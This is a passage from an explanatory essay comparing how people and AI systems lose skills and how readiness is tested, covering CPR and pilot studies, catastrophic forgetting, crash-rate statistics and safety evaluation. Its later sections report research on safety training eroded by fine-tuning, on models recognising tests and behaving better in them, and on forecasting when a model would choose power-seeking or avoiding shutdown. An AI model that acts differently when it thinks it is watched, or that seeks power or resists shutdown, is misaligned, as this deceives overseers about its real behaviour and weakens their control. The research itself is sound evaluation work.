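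Less frequent practice may be enough if each session is good. Silva, Couto and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills*, trained people on a simulator that gave feedback and found no difference between retraining after three months and after six. Overall scores were 96% at three months and 95% at six, and compression depth scores were 83% and 75%. The margins of error for depth overlapped, so the shorter interval may still have a modest advantage. Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2020) write in *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation* that the evidence supports brief, frequent training but has not established the best interval.

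### Choosing a refresher interval

A trainer can choose an interval by drawing a forgetting curve, setting a minimum level of performance and reading off when the curve reaches it. A simple curve is

P(t) = b + (a − b)e^(−kt)

Here P is performance after t months without practice, a is the level straight after training, b is the level that would remain after a very long time, and k sets the speed of forgetting. If the minimum level is m, the refresher is due at

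t = (1/k) ln((a − b) / (m − b))

Suppose, for illustration, that crews complete 95% of the steps in a procedure right after training and that this share would eventually fall to 35%. The half-life is the time it takes to fall halfway, to 65%, and the decay rate k is 0.693 divided by the half-life.

| Minimum share of steps | Refresher due, half-life 6.5 months | Refresher due, half-life 13 months |
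|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.7 months | 3.4 months |
| 75% | 3.8 months | 7.6 months |
| 65% | 6.5 months | 13 months |

Raising the standard from 65% to 85% means training almost four times as often. With a half-life of 6.5 months, crews who trained once a year would fall to 52% just before each session.

The curve describes an average, so by the time it falls to the minimum, many people are already below that level. Someone who forgets twice as fast reaches the 75% level after 1.9 months instead of 3.8. A cautious trainer would use a curve for people who forget faster, or test people and retrain each one when needed.

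Someone also has to decide how much skill retention is the safe minimum. *The Effect of "Online–Simulation–Bedside" Three-Step Teaching Method* describes a study of 205 medical students who retained 90% of their CPR skills after one month, 74% after 18 months and 62% after 30. With a minimum of 70%, these results gave a retraining interval of 18 to 24 months. A straight line between the last two points reaches 70% at 22 months. A minimum of 80% would have given an interval well under 18 months, but the results don't show which minimum would save more patients.

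The trainer should also measure the parts of the skill separately. If crews can still handle the controls after a year but forget within months how to diagnose a problem, retraining both on the same schedule will either waste time on the controls or come too late for the diagnosis. Airlines' recurrent simulator sessions combine both kinds of skill.

### Flying without the automation

Airline pilots spend most of a flight supervising automation, so they can work every week and still go years without practising some skills. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged about 17,800 flying hours, including 623 in the past year. All had learned to fly on basic instruments, but only two ever practised by switching off both the autopilot and the flight director, which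 shows pilots how to steer.

The pilots' handling had held up fairly well. With both aids off, they strayed off course on only 1 of 48 parts of the route during the arrival. They had more trouble with speed. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they missed 12 of 32 targets while climbing away from an abandoned landing.

The pilots did worse when they had to keep track of the flight themselves. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which automatically follows the route and moves on to each new stage. The pilots could still tune the older radio equipment, and 15 of 16 flew to the radio beacon. But seven misjudged the point where they should abandon the approach, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Four did not carry out a descent they had just read aloud from the chart. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind.

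The pilots also noticed faults more reliably than they diagnosed them. When an altimeter began to lag, all 16 said something was wrong, but only 11 checked it against the others, and 12 drifted from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed displays failed together, 15 of 16 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. Eight set it off at least four times, one of them 13 times. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in recurrent training did no better, perhaps because that practice covered only a few familiar failures.

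Every two minutes or so, the researchers asked pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Pilots who habitually stop monitoring the automation may lose the skill of navigating without it. But the study had only 16 pilots, and some may have been less attentive than others with or without automation.

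Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they inferred the decay rather than measured it. Some pilots may never have been good at these tasks. But the pattern matches an older study by Mengelkoch and colleagues, who trained pilots, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' control of the aircraft held up well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight deteriorated.

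### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, had described the underlying problem three decades earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She began by noting that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people, who then have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Taking over from a machine requires skill at the controls, which fades while the machine is in control. It also requires knowledge of the process, which people retrieve efficiently only if they use it often. An expert who has spent years monitoring may therefore have become a beginner again. Yet people usually have to take over when something is wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation.

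A person who takes over suddenly also lacks an up-to-date picture of the situation. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a sudden takeover leaves no time for this. Watching more carefully does not solve the problem, because people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens.

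Bainbridge thought the first automated plants relied on skills their operators had learned by running the process by hand, and that later operators would lack them. The best automation might therefore need the greatest investment in training, because it gives operators the least practice. She proposed that operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that was impractical.

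Casner's results support Bainbridge's argument more strongly for thinking skills than for physical ones. Bainbridge expected both to deteriorate, but the 747 pilots had mostly kept their physical skills. These pilots had also learned to fly by hand first, so the results can't show what happens to people who never learn to.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

Doctors who use AI during colonoscopies offer another way to test the argument. They examine the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen.

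*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

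This looks like the effect Bainbridge predicted, but disuse is an unlikely cause. Three months is a short time for doctors who have each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill. They also kept practising without AI, in 648 of the study's 1,382 later examinations. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the doctors came to rely on the software and became less attentive without it.

The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and the number of examinations nearly doubled. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that other differences probably remained. The researchers also did not record how long doctors spent looking, and busy doctors may have spent less time on it.

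Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the later examinations with AI, also below the 28.4% they had found before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues interpret this as AI partly making up for a loss of skill. But detection would also have fallen, with and without AI, if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of at least 5 millimetres.

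| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before it. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a moderate loss. But it is a better test of the effect of losing AI, because it removed the AI instead of alternating it with unaided work. Together, the two studies leave it uncertain whether AI makes doctors worse at colonoscopy. They provide little evidence about rare emergencies, since doctors look for polyps in every examination.

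### Why AI models forget

A model's abilities depend on its parameters, which do not change with disuse. A model that can handle an engine fire on the day of its release will be just as able to do so ten years later without a refresher, given the same input and surrounding software.

But developers seldom leave a model unchanged for that long. They train it further to add a language, correct a fault or improve its coding skills. This can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses earlier abilities as it learns from new data.

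Forgetting can occur even in a network with only two parameters, *a* and *b*. Suppose the network should output 1 for an engine fire and 0 for a normal engine start. Its output is *a* + *b* for a fire and only *a* for a normal start. Training on fires has left both parameters at 0.5, so it correctly outputs 1 for a fire. The developers then train it only on normal starts. This reduces *a* to 0, which corrects the output for a normal start but lowers the output for a fire to 0.5.

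The network could have had both skills, since setting a to 0 and b to 1 would give the right output each time. But the new data contained no fires, so training did not change b. Many abilities share a large model's billions of parameters, so the model can lose one in the same way without anyone noticing.

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this with simple sums. They taught a neural network to add one to other numbers, then to add two. As it learned the second set of sums, it quickly forgot the first, which does not normally happen when children learn to add.

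### Replaying old examples

The usual remedy is replay, in which developers mix old examples with the new ones. In the two-parameter network, training on fires and normal starts together would move a to 0 and b to 1. Replay is the closest counterpart to recurrent training, but developers need it when they change the model, regardless of how much time has passed.

Including old examples at random does little to keep a model prepared for rare emergencies. Suppose developers train a model on 95,000 new examples and 5,000 old ones, and an emergency made up one in 70,000 of the original examples. The chance that it appears among the 5,000 is only 7%. Developers have to include rare cases deliberately, as a simulator instructor does, so they need to know which ones they want to keep.

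They may no longer have the old data, especially if they are adapting a model that another company trained. One option is to have the original model produce examples of its own behaviour before the new training starts. Another is to discourage changes to important parameters. A method called elastic weight consolidation, which researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2017, trains the model to minimise

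L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i(θ_i − θ_i*)²

L_new is the error on the new task, θ_i* is the old value of parameter i, and F_i estimates how much the old task depends on that parameter. A larger λ protects old abilities more but makes the new task harder to learn. Rare abilities again get less protection, because developers usually estimate F_i as an average over old examples, and an emergency contributes almost nothing to that average.

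### What further training erases

The amount of forgetting depends on the kind of training. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal taught models new tasks by fine-tuning on example answers or by reinforcement learning. When the two methods reached similar performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had kept more of their earlier abilities. The best predictor of forgetting was how much the new training had changed the probabilities the model gave to its possible answers.

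The researchers' explanation is that reinforcement learning makes the model's own good answers more likely, so it tends to find a solution close to the original model. Fine-tuning pushes the model towards answers someone else wrote, which may be far from anything it would have produced. If this is right, fine-tuning a model on a handbook's exact wording could damage its other skills more than letting it practise the procedure in a simulator.

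A model's average score can rise even as it forgets some of what it knew. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, then further training makes it lose 60 of those answers and gain 80 others. Its score rises from 80% to 82%, although it now fails 7.5% of the questions it used to get right. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared models question by question. Applying fine-tuning or reinforcement learning directly to pretrained models caused low to moderate forgetting overall, with larger gains in mathematics and logic. Merging models, which combines the parameters of different versions, did not reliably prevent forgetting.

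Both studies used general tests of knowledge and reasoning, which would probably not reveal the loss of a single emergency procedure. If further training erased GPT-5.6-sol's near-perfect handling of one kind of engine failure in the simulated cockpit, its score on a broad test might not change. Developers can check for such losses with regression tests, which repeat old tasks before each release, but only for the emergencies included in those tests.

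Safety training gives a more direct example, because most users never ask a model for anything dangerous. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, on ordinary, harmless instructions. Both models then complied more often with harmful requests, although nobody had intended this. The case resembles the network that forgot about fires, since the new examples did little to reinforce refusal. Newer models may resist this effect better.

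### When the world changes

Competence can also go out of date while the skill stays intact. In 2010 the American Heart Association changed the order of CPR so that rescuers would start with chest compressions instead of first opening the airway and giving breaths. Someone who remembered their 2009 training perfectly would therefore delay the compressions. Airline pilots' training became outdated in a similar way in 2012, when the FAA told trainers to prioritize lowering the nose over maintaining altitude in a stall.

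A model with fixed parameters has this problem with everything it learned. If each procedure has a chance c of changing in a year, the share still current after t years is

(1 − c)^t

If a model has learned 200 procedures and each has, for example, a 5% chance of changing each year, about 20 would be out of date after two years. The model would carry them out as confidently as the rest. This distribution shift over time is hardest to notice for rare emergencies, because a procedure that nobody uses produces no failures to learn from. Pilots, by contrast, are told about changes through notices and refresher courses.

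Developers can supply a written procedure along with the task, which works if the procedure is current and the model follows it rather than what it learned in training. The model may favor an old procedure because decades of manuals and textbooks describe it, while only a few recent documents describe its replacement.

Developers can also retrain the model, but they then have to choose carefully which old examples to replay. Old examples preserve skills that are still correct, but they also teach outdated procedures. Replaying CPR lessons from before 2010, for example, would train the model to give breaths before chest compressions. Someone therefore has to check the old examples against current practice before each round of training, just as an airline has to revise its simulator exercises when a procedure changes.

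## Testing whether people and AI systems are ready

Airlines regularly test whether their pilots' skills have faded, but a simulator session has time for only a few emergencies, so the examiner has to judge from these how the pilot would handle others. Developers can give an AI system far more tests than any pilot could take, but they have weaker grounds for assuming that it will do equally well in situations they didn't test.

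### What an examiner infers

Regulators set how often airlines must train and check their pilots, and the airlines decide most of the details. Fletcher cites yearly simulator training in system failures and teamwork training spread over three years. In a typical check, the pilot abandons one take-off, continues another after an engine fails, and then flies an approach, a go-around (breaking off the approach and climbing away) and a landing on the remaining engine.

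A perfect score on these five tasks proves little by itself, because a pilot who got each one wrong 45% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing them all (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05).

Examiners can reasonably infer something about how a person would handle emergencies that weren't tested, because different emergencies require many of the same abilities. A pilot who handles an engine failure well has noticed a fault, kept control, found the right checklist and divided the work with a colleague, and would have to do the same after a hydraulic failure. Human abilities also tend to be correlated. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and later researchers found the same pattern across many kinds of mental test. Examiners can also assume a great deal of basic knowledge without testing it, such as knowing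 what smoke is.

The inference is far from perfect even for people. Airline pilots have all passed a selection process, so they differ less from one another than people in general do, and one ability probably predicts another less well among them. A pilot who passes a test on a failure may also struggle when the same failure comes unexpectedly, as pilots did in Casner's 2013 study.

### Uneven abilities in driving software

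Driving software may be good at one task and bad at another that a person would find almost identical. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* that a fixed set of scenarios is therefore not enough to show that an automated car is safe. They propose a licensing test for basic skills, and then a test in realistic traffic to estimate how often the car crashes.

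The researchers' licensing test has 14 kinds of situation that together account for 71.5% of crashes in the kind of city driving they studied. Each has dozens of cases. When another car cuts in, for example, the cases differ in the distance and the difference in speed between the two cars. The researchers grade each case by how hard the automated car must brake, compared with how hard human drivers braked in recorded traffic, and leave out cases that no human driver could have handled. They run each case three times, and the car fails the whole situation if it crashes even once.

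They tried the test in simulation on Autoware, an open-source driving system. It passed 6 of the 14 situations.

| Situation | Cases without a crash |
|---|---|
| A pedestrian crosses at a marked crossing | 50 of 50 |
| A pedestrian crosses somewhere else | 7 of 33 |
| Autoware joins a roundabout | 40 of 40 |
| Another vehicle joins while Autoware is on the roundabout | 19 of 74 |
| Autoware turns left | 53 of 53 |
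| Another vehicle turns left while Autoware goes straight on | 36 of 57 |

Autoware mostly failed to stop for pedestrians who were not on marked crossings. An examiner who had seen a human learner stop 50 times for people on marked crossings would hardly think to check whether the learner also stops for people elsewhere. In one case that the researchers rated as low risk, the pedestrian was 14.7 metres away, and the software braked too late and too gently. Autoware is probably well behind commercial robotaxis, so we can infer little about robotaxis from these scores, but the language models in AeroCopilotBench performed similarly unevenly across emergencies.

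Adding more scenarios would help only if someone thought of the right ones. In the second test, Autoware sometimes got stuck on a small roundabout after changing its path to avoid another vehicle. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position, which a list of scenarios would probably not have included. The researchers reported the fault, and Autoware's developers fixed it.

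Liu and colleagues also cite a finding that over 90% of automated cars' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, and they conclude that testers should not concentrate on rare cases. The finding supports testing ordinary driving as well, but it does not show that the cars handle rare situations well. Nearly all driving is ordinary, so most crashes would happen in ordinary conditions even if the cars were much worse in emergencies.

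### How much a clean record proves

A tester who cannot generalise from one task to another has to rely on the number of trials. If a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that leaves a 5% chance of seeing no failures:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

An agent that puts out 100 simulated engine fires in a row could therefore still have a failure rate as high as about 3%. It would need about 30,000 successes in a row to lower that upper bound to one in 10,000.

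Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, applied this to deaths on American roads, which in 2013 came to 1.09 per 100 million miles. Automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years. (The rate counts people killed. Some crashes kill several people, so the distance would be a little longer for fatal crashes.)

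That distance once looked out of reach, but Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 and was adding millions every week. The 275 million miles are enough only if nobody dies, though, and each death raises the requirement:

| Deaths | Miles needed for the same conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

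Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers its mileage still too low for a statistically significant result. Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a given limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that to estimate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths expected over that distance.

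The evidence on less severe outcomes is much stronger, because they are more common. Waymo counts 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. Three crashes could by chance come from a true average of almost 9, but not from one anywhere near 58. Waymo chose the method of comparison, but TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study of about 50 million miles also found fewer crashes for the robotaxis, at 1.28 per million miles against 4.06 for people.

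These are averages over mostly ordinary driving, and a car can have an excellent average while being unprepared for a particular emergency. The Waymo that drove into floodwater in San Antonio in April 2026 injured nobody, so it was not counted as an injury crash. The averages also combine miles driven by many versions of the software. Waymo combines them to have enough data, as safety researchers commonly do with other car technology, but a new version may behave differently in the situations that its developers changed. A tester who wanted the 3/n bound for the new version alone would have to start counting again.

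### Making rare events common in a test

Importance sampling gets more information from each simulated mile. The tester makes dangerous events far more frequent than they are on the road, then gives each result a weight that cancels out the exaggeration. The estimated crash rate is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ I(x_i) f(x_i)/g(x_i)

Here N is the number of simulated trips and x_i is what happens on trip i. I is 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it does not, f is the probability of x_i in real traffic, and g is its probability in the test.

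Suppose a pedestrian suddenly steps out on one trip in 100,000, and the car hits the pedestrian in 2% of those cases. The true rate is then one crash in 5 million trips. A simulator that copied ordinary traffic would need 500 million trips to produce 100 crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20%. If the tester instead makes a pedestrian step out on every second trip, 10,000 trips will produce about 5,000 such cases and 100 crashes. The tester then weights each crash by the real probability of a pedestrian stepping out divided by the simulated one, which is 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. The estimated rate is 100 × 0.00002/10,000, which matches the true rate of one in 5 million but takes 10,000 trips instead of 500 million.

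Real traffic is harder to exaggerate in this way, because a scene may contain dozens of vehicles, each making many decisions. The weight for a whole trip is the product of the weights for every decision the tester has altered. If the tester doubles the probability of a risky choice at 30 separate moments, a trip with all 30 risky choices gets a weight of about one in a billion, while other trips get very large weights, and a few of these can dominate the result. Liu and Feng note that this variation in weights can make importance sampling very inefficient in complex scenes.

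Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, found that testers can avoid much of the problem with small changes to simulated traffic. The surrounding cars drive normally nearly all the time, but one of them makes a dangerous move at a carefully chosen moment. The cars have to learn when to make that move, which is difficult because so few moments matter. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, therefore kept only the training data from moments when safety was at stake. They reported tests between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than in ordinary simulated traffic. They also drove a real car on test tracks, using augmented reality to surround it with simulated traffic.

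Liu and colleagues used this approach to estimate Autoware's crash rate at about 3 per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Ordinary simulation would have produced a usable estimate fairly quickly for a system that crashes so often. The speed-up matters more for systems that rarely crash, because their crashes are hard to find any other way.

Weighting cannot correct for an event that the simulator never produces. As *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) explains, the estimate is unbiased when the test can generate everything that real traffic can. Suppose the simulator includes the pedestrians but not flooded roads, which appear on one real trip in a million, and the car drives into the water half the time. The true accident rate is then 3.5 times the estimate. Running more simulated trips would make the tester more confident in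 the estimate without correcting the error.

The estimate also depends on how well the tester knows the real frequency of each event. Liu and colleagues checked their simulator by filling it with simulated human drivers, who crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records, and with a matching mix of crash types. This is good evidence that the simulator reproduces common human crashes, but not failures unique to automated cars, such as the queue of unanswered requests during the San Francisco power cut.

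### Knowing that it is a test

Even with an accurate simulator, test results will be misleading if the person or system behaves differently than in a real emergency. Pilots often know which failures to expect in a simulator and can study the procedures beforehand. An airline can vary the failures and their timing, but pilots will always know they are in a simulator.

A language model has to work out from its input whether a situation is real. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Signs that a scenario is a test can include an implausibly convenient temptation, a company with a generic name or a close resemblance to a published test. In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people.

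Later work suggests treating any single score of this kind with caution. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts from the tests that AI companies now report when they release a model, and transcripts of real use from varied sources. They found that 11.25% of the variation in measured awareness came from which model had written the real-use transcripts, and that changing this model could change the ranking. One possible reason is that models sometimes recognise a familiar writing style instead of a test. The wording of the question also mattered. A prompt that brought out one model's awareness very well could leave another's score close to chance, so a low score may only mean that the researchers asked in the wrong way.

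Their benchmark also measures how easily models recognise each test, so developers can find the least convincing tests and rewrite them. Recognition distorts the results only if it changes what the model does. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real situations, but recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. It will misbehave in only 1% of tests, and the developers will underestimate the problem by a factor of five. Tests can also overestimate the problem, if a model takes a risk in a simulated emergency because it has concluded that nobody can get hurt.

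Tests of pilots and models can be misleading for different reasons. A pilot who knows what is coming can prepare and perform better, an advantage that unexpected failures largely remove. Surprise is not enough to fix a test for a model that can tell invented emergencies from real ones, because it may recognise even an unfamiliar emergency as invented. Developers can instead base tests on records of real use, or weaken the internal activity that accompanies recognition and see whether behaviour changes, using the method Anthropic applied to its model's "desperate" and "calm" patterns.

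### Forecasting rare failures from ordinary samples

A language model answers so many questions that even very rare failures will occur. If a developer tries 900 questions and sees no harmful answers, the 3/n bound shows only that the rate of harmful answers is probably below one in 300. At that rate, the model could still give as many as 300 harmful answers to 90,000 questions.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from the same questions by measuring how close the model came to failing on each one. A model's answers are partly random, so a question it answers safely today may still have, say, a one in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful answer. The researchers call this chance the elicitation probability and estimate it by asking the question many times or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model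 would write a particular harmful answer. A high probability is like a near miss because it reveals a danger before anything has gone wrong.

They then forecast how bad the worst question will be in a larger set. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one question in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for large n it roughly follows

−ln Q(n) = c·n^(−k)

where c and k are constants that they fit to the ten riskiest questions in the test. Suppose the riskiest question in 100 has a probability of 0.0045% and the riskiest in 1,000 has 0.09%. The left-hand side falls from 10 to 7, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies it by 0.7. The forecast for the riskiest question in 10,000 is then 0.7%, and in 100,000 it is 3.2%.

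The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. That margin is wide, but a developer can still use the forecast to tell whether to expect a failure once a month or once a century. Across all their settings, the forecast was too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from the whole set of questions instead of the riskiest ones.

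They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet many different instructions, each assigning it a different job or personality, and forecast how likely it would be to choose an action such as seeking power or avoiding being switched off under the worst of them. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points when no instructions in the smaller set had made the model favour the bad action, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. These were multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently when it has to carry out a task.

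*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies similar statistics to 7,725 questions, with 25 paraphrases for each of 309 originals. Estimates from 30% of the questions closely predicted the risk in the other 70%. This was an easier forecast because the second set was little more than twice the size of the first. It would be easier still if paraphrases of the same question ended up in both sets.

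Jones and colleagues assume that test questions come from the same source as the questions a model receives in use, and they did not study what happens when they come from different sources. The assumption can fail because attackers change their questions when the first ones don't work, and users find new tasks for a model. The method therefore forecasts rare responses to familiar kinds of input, but in an emergency the input itself is usually rare. A developer could adapt the method by writing thousands of variations on one emergency, such as an engine fire with different instruments failing, and measuring how close the agent comes to a dangerous action in each. The forecast would apply to further variations of the same sort, but not to kinds of emergency the developer had left out.

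## Differences between preparing people and preparing machines

An examiner must interpret a pilot's test differently from an AI system's, partly because pilots and AI systems learn in such different ways. Some of these differences favour people, others favour machines, and a few have narrowed quickly.

### Practice and examples

An airline pilot spends a few days a year in a simulator, while a developer can put an AI agent through millions of simulated emergencies. But people need much less practice. In Landman's 2018 experiment, half an hour of varied practice prepared nine of ten pilots to land with a combination of failures they had never encountered.

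Sample efficiency measures how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. *PlayTrain* (2026) compared people with networks that learned simple video games from scratch by reinforcement learning. To match what people scored in 100 seconds, the networks needed a million steps on one game and 81 million on another. They never matched people on two of the eight games. Even at 60 steps a second, a person gets only 6,000 steps in 100 seconds.

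Machines need more examples than people do, but they can make up for this with speed. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the board-game program AlphaZero surpasses human champions after days of training, while the champions took years. If engineers can simulate an emergency accurately, they need little besides computing to supply the extra examples. The need for more examples matters more when nobody has simulated the emergency.

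Recent language models have changed this comparison. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested people and machines on unfamiliar games whose rules they had to discover. Averaged across the games, the median number of steps to a first win was 73 for the 32 human participants, 71 for the language model DeepSeek V3.2 and 4,657 for a network trained by reinforcement learning. The language model was helped by receiving the positions as text, along with general hints about such games.

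OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since done better than most people on a similar test. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of puzzle games without instructions and counts the actions people need on their first attempt. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and the median covers only those who finished the level. The games are turn-based and follow fixed rules, so they don't test how Astra would cope with time pressure or faulty instruments.

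The best people may still be better than AI agents at finding new strategies. In *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), the top human player scored higher than any agent. After doing worse than on their previous attempt, people set a new personal best on the next try 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents, which more often repeated a strategy that had already worked. The agents did better at long sequences of actions and exact calculation. An emergency can require both kinds of skill. For example, a crew may have to work through a long checklist and then recognise that it no longer fits the situation.

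A language model also loses what it learned during a game unless software saves it, while a pilot remembers the lesson, at least for a while. And a model may need few examples only when it has time to reason about them. When Botos and colleagues removed DeepSeek V3.2's written reasoning, the share of levels it solved fell from 65% to 18%.

### What people and models already know

People learn quickly partly because they already know a lot. A student pilot starts training with about 20 years' experience of balance, heat, smoke and other people's moods, whereas a language model starts from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

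*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models on 50 tasks on screens that kept changing, such as winning an online auction or steering a snake towards apples. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52.2% of attempts at the web tasks, compared with 7.3% for people. In the games, people succeeded in 72.0% of attempts and the best agent in 31.7%. The researchers think the models understood detailed instructions faster, while people were quicker to see and react to what was happening.

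The 27 participants were ordinary volunteers facing unfamiliar rules, so trained professionals would probably have done better on the web tasks. The models received labels for everything they could use on the screen and still did worse in the games.

Bodily and social experience helps people notice things in an emergency that nobody built a sensor for. A pilot may smell smoke, feel an unusual vibration or hear doubt in a colleague's voice. Learning from text helps a model recall rare precedents and handle large amounts of information. The Qantas 32 crew took about 50 minutes to work through their alerts. A model could read those alerts in seconds, but the simulated cockpit tests suggest it might then leave out a step.

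Either kind of experience can mislead. The inner ear can make a banked aeroplane feel level to a pilot in cloud, and general knowledge about fires led several models to close a vent that the Piper's handbook says to open. In one of Botos's games, DeepSeek V3.2 lost a life by touching an object labelled "GOLD". It reasoned that gold "might be a treasure", then considered whether the object was an enemy.

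Engineers can close part of the gap by adding microphones, smoke detectors and vibration sensors. But they have to decide in advance which sensors the system will need, and the system has to learn what unusual readings mean. People get most of this preparation from ordinary life.

### Copying a lesson and copying a flaw

A pilot cannot transfer a skill directly to a colleague, but a developer can copy a model's parameters exactly. A company can also update the software across a whole fleet, as Waymo did after the flood in San Antonio. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) explains that Waymo could act at once because it owned all the cars and did not have to notify individual owners.

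But copying spreads flaws just as widely, and an update that overwrites an old ability will remove it from every copy.

Suppose 1,000 human drivers each have an independent 10% chance of driving into a flood. About 100 will do so, almost certainly between 70 and 130. Now suppose 1,000 cars run identical software, and there is a 10% chance that the software has a flaw that sends them all into the water. The expected number is still 100, but the actual number is either 0 or 1,000. Real cars would approach the water from different positions, so the contrast would be less extreme. Even so, a city's rescue services could cope with 100 stranded cars much more easily than with 1,000.

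When developers find a flaw in a test or a minor accident, they can correct it in every copy of the machine before it does more harm, which is a clear advantage over preparing people. But if the first sign of a flaw is a large emergency that affects all the copies at once, people have the advantage.

### Two checkers

Shared flaws also weaken a common safeguard, which is to have one system check another. Suppose two checkers miss errors at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The correlation is 0 if a miss by one says nothing about the other, and 1 if two equally accurate checkers always miss the same errors. The chance that both miss an error is

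P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If each misses 10%, the first term is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%.

| Correlation | Both miss | Share of one checker's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 67% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 (identical) | 10% | 0% |

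Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge whether simple claims were true. They read each model's judgement from its internal activity and measured an average correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families.

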